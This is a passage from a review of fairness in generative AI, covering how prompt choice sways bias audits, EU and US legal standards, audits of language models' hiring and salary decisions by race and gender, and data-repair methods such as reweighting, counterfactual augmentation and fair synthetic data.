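Even auditors who agree on a standard can reach opposite verdicts, because they also have to choose the prompts. Vladimirova and colleagues demonstrated this with the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They had it write about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations, using four kinds of prompt. With five wordings, two sampling settings and five random seeds for each combination, this came to 3,200 outputs. For each kind of prompt, Vladimirova and colleagues reported how often stereotyped words appeared in the outputs about whichever of the four groups fared worst:

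| Kind of prompt | Rate for the worst-off group |
|---|---|
| Memo from a human resources department | 4% |
| Description of a job applicant | 6.5% |
| Notes on an incident at work | 13% |
| Continuation of a story | 23% |

An auditor who flags rates above 5% would pass the model on the memos and fail it on the stories. Each rate comes from 200 outputs, so chance could easily explain the gap between 4% and 6.5%, but not the gap between 4% and 23%.

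The experiment is good evidence that a fixed threshold gives unstable verdicts, but weaker evidence that the model's bias towards any one group changes with the prompt. In the stories, all four groups exceeded 5%, perhaps because stories contain more of these words whoever they are about. When Vladimirova and colleagues pooled all the prompts, the four groups looked nearly identical.

Their remedy is a Fairness Card, a short document to accompany any model or paper that makes a claim about fairness. Its writers would state which version they tested and for what use, which harms and groups they considered, and which prompts, sampling settings and scoring methods they chose. They would also explain how they counted refusals, where they set the threshold for failure, what they did to reduce bias, and how they will monitor the system after release. Companies would have to cover the whole product,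 including its filters and hidden instructions, while academics could use a shorter version.

Vladimirova and colleagues argue that comparable tests are needed even if, as some people will say, the real problem lies in the data or the training. Without such tests, nobody can tell whether better data helped or whether the harm moved elsewhere, for instance into refusals. They also argue that making models safer and better aligned may not make them fair, because such training improves average behaviour and could still leave one group worse off. They accept that all evaluation of generative models depends on prompts, but think that fairness suffers more because a small change can turn a finding of equality into one of discrimination.

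Vladimirova and colleagues also answer Anthis and colleagues, whom they cite for the view that fairness needs local rules and not universal benchmarks. They argue that if each hospital or employer adjusts a model to its own needs, people will need comparable evidence about the results even more. The reply is sensible, but in making it they concede the main point, since a card records which standard someone used and can't show that it was the right one. They acknowledge this, and also that a company could pick prompts that make its model look good and then fill in the card honestly. Their claim that fairness failures are ultimately an evaluation problem is therefore too strong. Better reporting would make a fault like Gemini's easier to find, but someone would still have to decide what the tool should draw and then change the tool.

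### Standards in law

For some decisions, legislators have chosen a standard. Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act covers the data used to develop high-risk systems, which include many tools for hiring and credit scoring. The data must be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also examine the data for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps against any they find.

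These duties correspond roughly to data deviation and data bias, and a dataset can meet one while failing the other. An employer's complete archive of prejudiced decisions would represent its past applicants perfectly but should still fail the examination for bias. Under the Act, representativeness depends on the people on whom the developer intends to use the system. That makes sense for a hiring tool but gives little guidance on a corpus for a model with no particular purpose. An early draft required complete and error-free data without qualification. Raman and colleagues interpret the softer final wording as recognition that bias depends on context.

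The duties do not apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendment also extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. Auditors need such data because they can't compare groups without knowing who belongs to them.

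American discrimination law concerns decisions more than datasets. As Emory and Grossman explain in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice*, courts recognise two forms of illegal discrimination. Disparate treatment is intentionally disadvantaging a protected group, and disparate impact is using a seemingly neutral practice that has discriminatory effects. A correspondence test is closer to a test of disparate treatment, while the four-fifths rule concerns outcomes.

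The two forms can conflict in the same way as the fairness criteria. In the shortlisting example, an employer could equalise the selection rates by setting a lower threshold for group B, but the Civil Rights Act forbids employers from adjusting test scores by race or sex. The usual solution is to find another selection method that predicts performance equally well but excludes fewer people from the disadvantaged group.

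Disparate impact is often the more natural claim when nobody intended a model to discriminate, so federal policy on such claims matters. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The order could not repeal the Civil Rights Act, which has explicitly allowed disparate-impact claims in employment since 1991, so rejected job applicants could still bring them in court.

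## Which groups current models favour when they make decisions

If models mostly copy their training data, the groups that employers and lenders have treated worse should also do worse in the models' decisions. If learning and sampling exaggerate skews in the data, those groups should be at a greater disadvantage than when people decide. If post-training determines which group is favoured, that group should differ between developers and between model generations. And if the result depends on the test, the same model should look fair in one audit and unfair in another. Hiring is the easiest place to compare these predictions, because economists have run the same matched tests on human employers.

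### A reversal after 2023

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* follows the design of one such test, a field experiment at 108 large American companies. It uses about 6,000 real entry-level job postings, with four pairs of applicants for each. The applicants in each pair have the same education, work history, age and gender, but one has a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. Fourteen models, released between May 2023 and April 2026, play a hiring manager and decide whether to offer each applicant a phone interview.

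GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, gave yes decisions for White names 2.12 percentage points more often than for Black names. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant difference. With fourteen tests, chance could explain the two smallest of the nine gaps. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points. Of the twelve other models tested for gender, ten favoured women and two showed no difference.

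The table gives some of the gaps in percentage points. Positive numbers mean the model favoured White names or men, and negative numbers mean it favoured Black names or women.

| Model | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Not significant | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (not significant) |
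| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

The name usually made no difference to the answer. GPT-3.5-turbo gave the two applicants different answers in 5.8% of pairs, choosing the White name in 953 of them and the Black name in 443. Llama 3.1 8B, which had the largest gap in favour of Black names, gave different answers in about 15% of pairs, choosing the Black name in roughly 2,180 and the White name in roughly 1,460. Llama's overall gap is larger, but GPT-3.5-turbo was more one-sided when the name mattered. All the models ran at a temperature of 0, so a name's effect was counted only if it changed the answer between yes and no.

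It is unclear whether GPT-3.5-turbo exaggerated human prejudice, because sources cite different gaps from the same field experiment. The researchers compare the model's gap of 2.12 points with a gap of 1.6 points in the experiment, after adjustment for employer and occupation. Keita and colleagues cite a gap of 2.1 points, almost the same as the model's.

The researchers suggest that post-training first pushed models towards minority applicants and then, as methods improved, towards neutrality. This is consistent with the race gap in OpenAI's models, which went from +2.12 in GPT-3.5-turbo to −0.61 in GPT-4o-mini, released in July 2024, and then to about zero in GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026. But the researchers didn't test the explanation, and GPT-3.5-turbo had also been through post-training, so its gap can't be attributed to pre-training data alone. Comparisons of base and post-trained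 models have also mostly found that post-training enlarges an existing advantage for women and Black applicants rather than reversing a disadvantage.

Results from one model are also weak evidence about a whole generation. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* tested seven models from around 2023, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of LLaMA 2. Across all seven, the models were 14.46% more likely to hire women than men with identical résumés. GPT-3.5-turbo may therefore have been unusual on gender even for its time.

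### Audits that disagree

Other audits have found models that favour men. eWeek reports that Sugat Chaturvedi and Rochana Chaturvedi ran more than 40 million simulations using 332,044 job advertisements from an Indian government portal. They asked mid-sized open-source models to choose between a man and a woman with equal qualifications. Most of the models recommended men more often, especially for higher-paying jobs. The 20 post-trained models in Wang, Shen and Thaler's study faced similar choices and all favoured women, so having to choose between two applicants can't explain the preference for men. The remaining possible explanations are differences in the country, the job advertisements, the prompts and the models.

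A well-known experiment, described in Science News Explores' *AI job-screening tools are very prejudiced, study finds*, found that AI models preferred résumés with men's names nearly 90% of the time. They preferred names common among Black people less than 10% of the time, and never favoured Black men. According to Keita and colleagues, these were embedding models, which software can use to rank résumés by how closely they match a job description. Such preferences could harm applicants, but the experiment doesn't show what a chatbot would do if an employer asked it for a decision.

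Results can also depend on the combination of race and gender. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave women higher scores but Black men lower ones. An auditor who compared only women with men would have missed the lower scores for Black men.

*Minimal But Conditional* (2026), another audit of résumé screening, argues that the published evidence is mixed partly because most studies test a single condition. It adds that researchers rarely check whether their method could detect bias. This check matters most for the newest models, whose gaps between groups are often close to zero. Such a result may mean that names don't affect the model's decisions, or that the test was too insensitive to detect their effect.

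### Gaps that change direction with the occupation

*Automating inequality?*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026, suggests another reason why audits of gender disagree. The study covered six models from different developers, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B (Antipov, *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, 2026). The models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 American occupations and then scored the applicants. The prompts assigned each applicant's gender at random (Bot Mutiny, *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening*, 2026), so a consistent difference between women and men must come from the models.

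Women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where women hold less than 10% of the jobs, and higher by about the same proportion where women hold more than 80%. The average gap across all the occupations was close to zero.

The researchers also simulated a first round of screening. In the occupations with the fewest women, female applicants were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to get through. A small difference in scores can have a larger effect on selection if many applicants score close to the cut-off.

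The gap had two sources. First, gender itself affected the models' scoring, because some scores changed when the researchers changed only the stated gender on a finished résumé. Second, the models had written different résumés for women and men. Women's résumés more often mentioned friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct signs of gender, a separate program could still identify the intended gender 81% of the time. Hiding applicants' names would therefore not remove all the signs of gender from résumés that a model helped to write.

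Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, says in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that the models mirror the labour market, penalising women or men wherever they are a minority. Carrasco Farré thinks this explains why earlier studies contradicted one another.

The pattern fits the view that models learn unfairness from data, but the training data may contain no unfair hiring decisions. A model could learn which people usually hold a job and then treat that as evidence of who would be good at it. The fact that few mechanics are women doesn't show how good any particular woman is as a mechanic, or even whether employers turn women away.

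Gaps that cancel out across occupations can't explain all the contradictions, however. Wang, Shen and Thaler averaged over 177 occupations and still found a clear advantage for women. Llama 3.3 70B also favoured women overall in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. The occupation, the model and the way the auditor asks all seem to matter.

### Women often get lower salary estimates

Salary estimates favour men more consistently than hiring decisions do. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, the same models that hired women more often tended to offer them less money. For each résumé, the researchers asked the models separately how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire the person, and what annual pay to offer. All of the seven models except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less on average. The gap across all industries was less than three cents on the dollar, but in one test of consulting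 jobs Mistral offered women 89 cents for every dollar it offered men.

Keita and colleagues had five models estimate salaries from résumés in two separate roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior human resources expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions of the résumés received higher estimates, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The male versions also received higher estimates within each of the six racial and ethnic groups tested, while differences between those groups were less consistent.

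However, the male and female versions also differed in wording, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Keita and colleagues tested the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns, using 300 résumés and four models. Masculine wording raised the estimate in every case. A man's name, title and pronouns raised it in three of the four models when they acted as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when they acted as a senior expert. So a considerable part of the gap comes from how a résumé describes someone. Models also tend to describe women and men differently when they write résumés.

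In the study of 98 occupations, the models recommended 1.6% less pay for women when the prompt stated the applicant's gender. On a monthly salary of $5,000, that is about $79. In occupations where the real pay gap is especially wide, the difference reached about $186. When only a name indicated gender, five of the six models still recommended less for women in those occupations, but GPT 5.4 recommended more.

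These gaps are much smaller than the difference in average earnings between men and women. In 2024, American women working full time earned about 84 cents for every dollar men earned. This comparison doesn't show that models are fairer than employers, because the earnings figure includes differences in occupation and experience, which the audits hold constant.

Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026) reports that researchers at Harvard and MIT analysed 86,000 AI responses and found that salary advice for otherwise identical candidates depended on gender. Such advice can affect people's pay even if no employer uses AI, because a woman who trusts a low estimate may ask for less.

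It is unclear why models hire women more readily than men but offer them lower salaries. A question about whether to hire a woman looks like a test of fairness, and post-training may have taught models to be careful with such questions. A request for a salary looks more like a request for a fact, so a model may answer it from the salaries in its training data, which are lower for women. Nobody has confirmed this explanation in these experiments.

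### What happened to real applicants

All of these audits used invented applicants or altered résumés. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) instead analysed about 4.2 million real applications, which 3.4 million people submitted to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. All the employers used screening software from one company, pymetrics.

The software used classifiers, not a generative model. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. The classifier for each position compared an applicant's play with that of at least 50 current employees and either recommended the applicant or did not. It received no names or résumés. The study therefore can't show whether language models favour a group, but it shows how an audit of a real system can go wrong.

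Taken together, the results looked acceptable. The software recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.90 (52.5 / 58.3), above the four-fifths threshold of 0.80.

Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately, since American rules judge discrimination job by job. They counted a position as disadvantaging a group if its impact ratio was below 0.8 and the result was unlikely to be due to chance. They found that 10.6% of positions disadvantaged Black applicants and 5.3% disadvantaged Asian applicants. These positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black people. If every group applying to them had been recommended at the rate of the most successful group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would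 have passed.

In the pymetrics data, a minority of positions had large racial gaps, but the average was lower because many other positions had small gaps or none. Few gaps cancelled each other out, as women's gains and losses did in the study of 98 occupations, because only 0.5% of the pymetrics positions disadvantaged White applicants.

The figures cover only the roughly 40% of applicants who stated their race. Bommasani and colleagues also left out positions with fewer than 30 such applicants, and they expect the true number of harmful positions to be higher.

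These disparities arose even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from each classifier. Stanford University (2026) reports that the researchers don't yet know why the tools are biased. One plausible cause is that employers' current staff served as the model of a good candidate. If an employer's staff were mostly White, and groups differed in how they played the games, a classifier could favour White applicants without any information about race.

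The software also tended to reject the same people repeatedly. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If each application had independently faced the average rejection rate of 41.8%, the figure would have been about 3%. Among those who applied for ten, 4% received no recommendation.

Bommasani and colleagues attribute this to many employers relying on one vendor. In the earlier field experiment with human employers, repeated rejections were about as common as independent decisions would produce. This comparison is limited evidence for their explanation, because the experimenters designed their résumés to be equally appealing, while real applicants vary in ability and weak ones will be rejected often whoever screens them. But pymetrics reused a person's game results for up to 330 days, so one poor session could affect many applications.

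Some of these people might have succeeded elsewhere. The researchers asked pymetrics to run a sample of applicants through 495 of its classifiers, and each of the 939 people with results received a recommendation from at least 52 of them. In a more realistic simulation, people had to apply for 25 positions to reduce their risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, whereas ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

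### Dialect, lending and medicine

A model could favour Black names and still disadvantage people who write in African American English. Keita and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues in which language models suggested less prestigious jobs for speakers of the dialect. That study and *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* tested different models and tasks, so they don't show that any one model does both. Post-training may discourage a model from reacting to obvious signs of race without changing what it has learned about the dialect. If so, an audit based only on names would miss discrimination that affects people in ordinary conversations with a chatbot, where they may never state their race.

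Hofmann and colleagues' result on dialect best fits the view that models copy prejudice from their training data. This result is less certain than the findings about names, because models in dialect tests may be reacting partly to informal language in general.

A lending model may widen a racial gap even if its decisions don't depend on race. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* cites 2022 research on conventional predictive models, not chatbots, which found that machine learning can predict loan defaults more accurately but also increase disparities between racial groups, because some groups gain more than others from better predictions.

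Suppose 80% of applicants in one group and 60% in another would repay a loan. A bank that can't tell who will repay might approve everyone. A model that predicted repayment perfectly would approve 80% of the first group and 60% of the second, for an impact ratio of 0.75. It would make fewer mistakes than the bank, but it would create a disparity that fails the four-fifths rule.

A correspondence test would not detect this disparity. Language models could have a similar effect if they extract more information from bank statements and letters than older software did. A lending audit therefore needs both matched applications and results for a real pool of borrowers.

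In medicine, even a gap between matched cases may be justified, because a patient's age, sex or ancestry can change the likelihood of a disease. A model that copied the population would keep such links, but in Plečko's study Qwen 3.5 27B almost eliminated the direct link between race and diabetes.

An auditor who changes only a patient's sex in a description of chest pain also needs doctors to decide what care each version requires. Otherwise, a model could pass by giving everyone the same advice, even if it suited only men. The auditor would also have to check for both too little and too much care, since sending one group for more tests could mean better care or unnecessary procedures, depending on what the patients need.

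### Which predictions hold up

Copying of human discrimination explains the results for some groups much better than for others. Human employers discriminate against older and disabled applicants at least as severely as against ethnic minorities, according to a meta-analysis that Keita and colleagues cite. Most post-trained models in the studies by Wang, Shen and Thaler and by Bone and colleagues also penalised older and disabled applicants. The lower pay that models give women, and their lower scores for women in male-dominated jobs, also follow historical patterns. Black applicants are the main exception. Human employers still disadvantage them, but most recent models treat Black and White names nearly alike or slightly favour Black names.

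There is less evidence that models exaggerate human bias in these decisions. Where researchers have comparable figures for people, the gaps between groups are usually similar or smaller in the models' decisions. Even a small gap can affect many applicants, though, if thousands of employers use the same model.

The change in OpenAI's models over three years and the differences between developers are some evidence that post-training can alter who benefits. They don't prove it, because developers also changed the pre-training data and model size. Developers have also since released newer models than most of those in these audits.

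The prediction that results change with the test has the most support. The same applicant can do better or worse depending on the occupation, the output requested and whether a name or an explicit statement indicates the group. But several studies using different models, résumés and questions found lower salary estimates for women, so this pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one audit's design.

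Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same models several versions of the same applications, with race or gender indicated by a name, a statement or a way of writing. They would need to ask for both a hiring decision and a salary, and report each occupation separately. They should also include a model with a deliberately added bias, to check that the test can detect it. Running the full test on saved versions of a model from each stage of training would show when a gap first appears, and comparing models trained on different data would help to show why.

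Deployed systems add prompts, filters and cut-offs, so someone also has to examine those systems in use. Bommasani and colleagues could do this because pymetrics gave them its data and had no right to veto their findings. Court cases may be another way to examine them. In June 2026, according to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim, Bot Mutiny reports, but Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of them.

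## Whether repairing the data repairs the model

Audits of finished models can't isolate the effect of the training data. A cleaner test is to repair the data, train the same model again, and see whether the unfairness disappears. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 training recipes, but these varied the mixture and quality of web text without targeting stereotypes, so the comparison didn't test such a repair.

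If repairing the data works, that is strong evidence that the data were a cause. Failure is weaker evidence that they were not, because the repair may have missed part of the problem.

### Reweighting

The simplest repair keeps every example as it is and changes how much each one counts. Choi, Grover and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*, worked out how to do this for image generators without labelling anyone's gender or race. The developer needs a large training set and a smaller reference set with the desired mix of people. A classifier learns to tell which of the two sets a picture came from. If it gives picture $x$ a probability $c(x)$ of coming from the reference set, the weight of that picture is

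$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}=\gamma\,\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)},$$

where $\gamma$ is the number of training pictures the classifier saw for each reference picture. The generator then learns from both sets, and its penalty on each picture from the training set is multiplied by that picture's weight.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 training photographs show women and 100 show men, while the reference set is half women and half men. Each photograph of a man gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, and each photograph of a woman gets 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56, so each group now counts as 500 photographs. A classifier that saw equal numbers from both sets would give a man's photograph an 83% chance of coming from the reference set, which leads to about the same weight, since 0.83 / 0.17 is about 5.

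However, 100 photographs of men still contain only 100 photographs' worth of information. A standard formula gives the number of unweighted examples that would produce equally precise averages:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{1000^2}{900\times 0.56^2+100\times 5^2}\approx 360.$$

The 1,000 photographs therefore provide about as much statistical information as 360 equally weighted ones. If only one of the 1,000 showed a man, its weight would be 500, and the set would provide about as much information as four. If none did, reweighting couldn't help.

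Choi and colleagues tested the method on photographs of celebrities, using a training set that was 90% women. They compared it with a generator trained on the same pictures with equal weights. On average across reference sets of different sizes, reweighting brought the generator's mix of women and men 49.3% closer to parity. With a training set that was 80% women, the improvement was 23.9%. Image quality fell slightly, and the reference set alone was too small to train a generator that produced recognisable faces.

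This is good evidence that each group's share of the data affects its share of the output, because the generator's design stayed the same. Reweighting corrects for deviation from the reference set. If that set represents parity instead of the real population, reweighting can also offset bias in the shares. But it doesn't change what any picture shows, and Choi and colleagues note that the added pictures of the rarer group vary less in other ways, because the generator had fewer examples of that group to learn from.

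### Balancing pictures and captions

A dataset with equal numbers of women and men can still show them in very different jobs, so the balancing method that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues used on CLIP models also addresses bias in associations. It gives each image-text pair a weight between 0 and 1, chosen so that gender no longer correlates with occupation, and keeps the pair with a probability that depends on its weight. The method kept about 90% of the pairs.

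In their largest comparison, they trained two versions of a newer model, SigLIP, on 10 billion examples each. They then showed the model one photograph of a man and one of a woman, and asked which person had a given occupation. The table gives the gap between the probabilities of choosing the man and the woman, in percentage points, for the most skewed occupation:

| Test photographs | Original data | Balanced data |
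|---|---|---|
| FairFace (faces) | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| UTKFace (faces) | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP (people in everyday scenes) | 28.4 | 20.5 |

On FairFace, the model chose one gender about 69% of the time, a gap of 38.8 points. Balancing the data reduced that share to 65%. Across the three tests, 72% to 88% of the gap remained.

One likely reason is that a model can learn a link indirectly. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues give the example that a model may link pilots with men even if the data show equal numbers of male and female pilots, because a cockpit looks like a machine and machines may appear more often with men elsewhere in the data. They tried to remove such links by also balancing gender against words such as "computer" and "briefcase". The models then favoured one gender less in unrelated pictures, but the repair had less effect on occupations, probably because the method couldn't satisfy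 so many conditions at once. The SigLIP comparison included these extra words, so a narrower repair might have done better on occupations.

With better-filtered data, the balanced SigLIP model did slightly better than the original on every quality test reported, including object recognition (77.5% against 77.0%). In earlier runs, balancing had made models worse at matching pictures with captions, because it removed many pictures of people.

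These models match texts to pictures and don't generate either. But Recasens and colleagues saw a similar problem when language models generated equal numbers of people from each group and still reproduced the link between race and income. Bias may also have sources that no list of words covers. *Systematic literature review on bias mitigation in generative AI* (Afreen, Mohaghegh and Doborjeh, 2025) describes a test in which a wide range of language models showed significant gender bias even on sentences without strongly gendered associations.

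### Swapping groups in text

Counterfactual augmentation adds a copy of each sentence with the group changed. If a corpus contains "The doctor finished his shift", the developer adds "The doctor finished her shift". The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as a primary technique for balancing data. The technique mainly treats bias. Its advantage over balancing a list of occupations is that the copy keeps every other word, which weakens the link between gender and all of those words at once.

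Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, ran the kind of experiment that this question needs, though on a very small scale. They trained the same model from scratch on different versions of a corpus of 100 million words, in which male words were twice as common as female ones. They scored each model on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, the two collections of stereotyped sentences, and on tests of grammar and basic knowledge:

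| Change to the corpus | Stereotype score | Language skill |
|---|---|---|
| Gender-swapped copies added | Clearly lower | Slower to develop, then almost as good |
| As many random sentences duplicated | Slightly lower | Similar loss |
| Race and gender references swapped at random by a language model | Lower than with swapped copies | Slightly better |
| Toxic sentences rewritten by a language model | Slightly lower | Slightly better |
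| Toxic sentences deleted | Much lower | Slightly worse |
| As many non-toxic sentences deleted | Smaller drop than from deleting toxic ones | Slightly worse |

The second row matters most for the argument about causes. Adding swapped copies made the corpus 59% larger, so the improvement could have come from repetition. But duplicating random sentences had little effect on bias, so most of the improvement must have come from the swaps. The result also held across four random seeds.

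This supports the view that the data cause stereotypes, but the models were tiny and filled in missing words instead of writing text. They weren't capable enough for realistic tasks, and stereotype scores are a poor guide to decisions about people. Trhlik and colleagues recommend using such models to find promising repairs, which researchers would then have to confirm on larger models.

Mechanical swaps also produce false sentences. "American women won the right to vote in 1920" becomes a claim about men, and a sentence about a pregnant woman may become medical nonsense. A model that learns from enough of these could become less accurate about women's history or health. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) addresses a related problem, that simple swaps ignore a sentence's social context and may match real text poorly. Its method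 uses a large language model to write richer alternatives, then discards those for which the smaller model being corrected has too much uncertainty. This reduced gender bias without harming language skill. But the filter checks plausibility rather than facts, so false sentences that sound natural can still pass.

For race, it is less clear what to swap. A program can exchange names or words such as "Black" and "White", but replacing a name doesn't change the dialect someone writes in or the neighbourhood they describe.

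### Deleting abuse

Filtering out abusive text addresses bias, since it removes prejudice that the corpus records accurately. In the experiment by Trhlik and colleagues, 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful, and deleting them lowered the stereotype score far more than rewriting them did. They suggest that the language model used for rewriting may have added its own biases to the corpus.

But a filter that removes bias can cause deviation, as the word list that Stranisci and colleagues audited may have done for transgender people and women. A stereotype score may not detect this problem. A model trained on very little text about transgender people might produce few stereotypes about them but could also give them bad advice.

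Even filters unrelated to abuse can unbalance a dataset. Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026), in *SynthFaces*, generated faces spread almost perfectly evenly across age groups, then removed pictures with visual flaws and faces that were too similar. The imbalance in age rose from 0.0001 to 0.12, on a measure where 0 means a perfectly even spread, because the filters removed more pictures from some groups than from others. A developer therefore needs to check the balance again after all the filtering.

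### Collecting what is missing

The obvious remedy for deviation is to collect more data from the people who are missing. In the example with 900 women and 100 men, adding 800 photographs of men would produce a balanced set of 1,800 equally weighted photographs, whereas reweighting gave the equivalent of 360. The new photographs would also show men whom the original set didn't include.

This remedy seems to have less experimental support than the others, at least for generative models. PULSE's developers retrained their system on a more diverse collection, but their accuracy figures don't separate the effect of the added faces from that of other differences between the collections. Ceccon and colleagues found that including a disadvantaged group often did little to make classifiers fairer, and could do harm if the labels reflected prejudice.

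Testing a data repair would be cheaper in post-training. Wang and colleagues found little material on disability in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. A developer could add more, repeat post-training and see whether the penalty against disabled applicants shrinks.

### Fair synthetic data

Developers who can't collect real data can generate synthetic data, but these tend to be worst for the groups that most need extra data. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two causes. A generator has fewer examples of a small group to learn from, so its estimates for that group are less precise. A generator may also be too simple to represent a group whose characteristics are related in complicated ways, however many examples it has. Training a separate generator for each group can help with the second problem but worsen the first, because each generator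 then learns only from its own group's data.

Andrey and colleagues assume that the real data are sound and ask whether synthetic records are equally faithful to every group. Their approach addresses deviation from the real data. Other methods address bias in the real data by deliberately generating synthetic data that are fairer.

Karpukhin and colleagues recently trained a face recognition system on about 500,000 synthetic pictures, balanced by race, age and gender, and measured how often it failed to recognise that two pictures showed the same person. Across five tests, the failure rate for the worst-off racial group was on average 1.10 times the overall rate. The ratio was 1.28 and 1.53 for systems trained on two other synthetic datasets.

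The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of balance, because the datasets also differed in size and in how the pictures were made. The balanced system was also less accurate overall, and a higher failure rate for everyone can make this ratio look better. If the worst-off group fails 6% of the time and the overall rate is 4%, the ratio is 1.5. Adding 10 percentage points to both rates lowers the ratio to 1.14, even though the system now fails more often.

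The researchers also fine-tuned an image generator that places a given person in new scenes. On a balanced test set, the similarity between the original and generated faces rose from 68.6 to 71.3, with gains across age and racial groups. They did not compare these results with fine-tuning on an unbalanced set, so some of the gain may have come from extra training on faces.

Asking an ordinary image generator for a balanced mix is easier but produces less variety. When Karpukhin and colleagues cycled through different ages, races and genders in their prompts for FLUX.2, the groups became much more even. But the faces were less distinct from one another than with a generic prompt, and far less distinct than with the team's own method. *AIM-Fair* (2025) similarly warns that hand-written prompts can produce stereotyped pictures and introduce new skews, such as in age or hairstyle. Its method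 uses prompts written by a language model, which adds variety but may also add bias.

The most serious failure is that data can look fair and still train an unfair model. van Breugel and van der Schaar (2023), in *Beyond Privacy*, explain how with an abstract example, which is easy to translate into hiring. Suppose 60% of women and 10% of men in an employer's records have a career break. The employer shortlisted 20% of applicants with a break and 50% of those without one. A publisher copies the records but assigns each person's gender at random:

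| | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original records | 32% | 47% | 0.68 |
| Synthetic records | 39.5% | 39.5% | 1.00 |
| Model trained on synthetic records, used on real applicants | 32% | 47% | 0.68 |

The figures assume equal numbers of women and men. The synthetic records pass any test for a link between gender and shortlisting, but they still contain the penalty for career breaks, and real women still have more breaks than real men. *FairDiffuseVQVAE* (2026), which presents another method for generating fair records, cautions that a model trained on debiased data may appear fair "while operating in a biased world".

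van Breugel and van der Schaar point out that a generator can avoid this problem if its designers know how people will use the final model. For a general-purpose language model, nobody does. Removing a penalty that the model relied on can also cost a lot of accuracy. *Can Synthetic Data be Fair and Private?* (2025) tested DECAF, a generator that removes unfair causal links. The score in the table is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing:

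| Training data | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Real records | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Ordinary synthetic records (CTGAN) | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Fair synthetic records (DECAF) | 0.51 | 0.71 |

The ordinary generator lost little or nothing, so most of DECAF's loss probably came from the fairness constraints or from how DECAF implements them. The resulting model was useless on the first dataset. Measured accuracy is expected to fall somewhat when the test data contain the same prejudice, because the predictions of a model that stops copying unfair decisions will differ from those decisions. A low score therefore doesn't measure how much real ability the model lost.

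### Trillions of words

Some of these repairs become impractical for a modern corpus. Olmo 3's pre-training used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. If gender-swapped copies enlarged that corpus by 59%, as they did the small one, they would add about 3.5 trillion tokens, and training would take correspondingly more compute. Swapping references in place avoids this, but doing it well requires a language model to read the whole corpus. Rewriting only the toxic 3.39% would still involve about 200 billion tokens.

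Reweighting scales better, because a small classifier can score each document once and the developer can then sample documents according to their weights. But reweighting can't create new text. A language that makes up 0.1% of the corpus has 5.9 billion tokens, and raising its share to 1% with new text would take another 54 billion. Many languages have far less than that online.

Adding a small amount of curated data at the end of training would take far fewer resources. In the CLIP experiments, this largely corrected the models' general lean towards men or women but did much less to weaken the links between gender and occupation. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues therefore recommend balanced data from the start.

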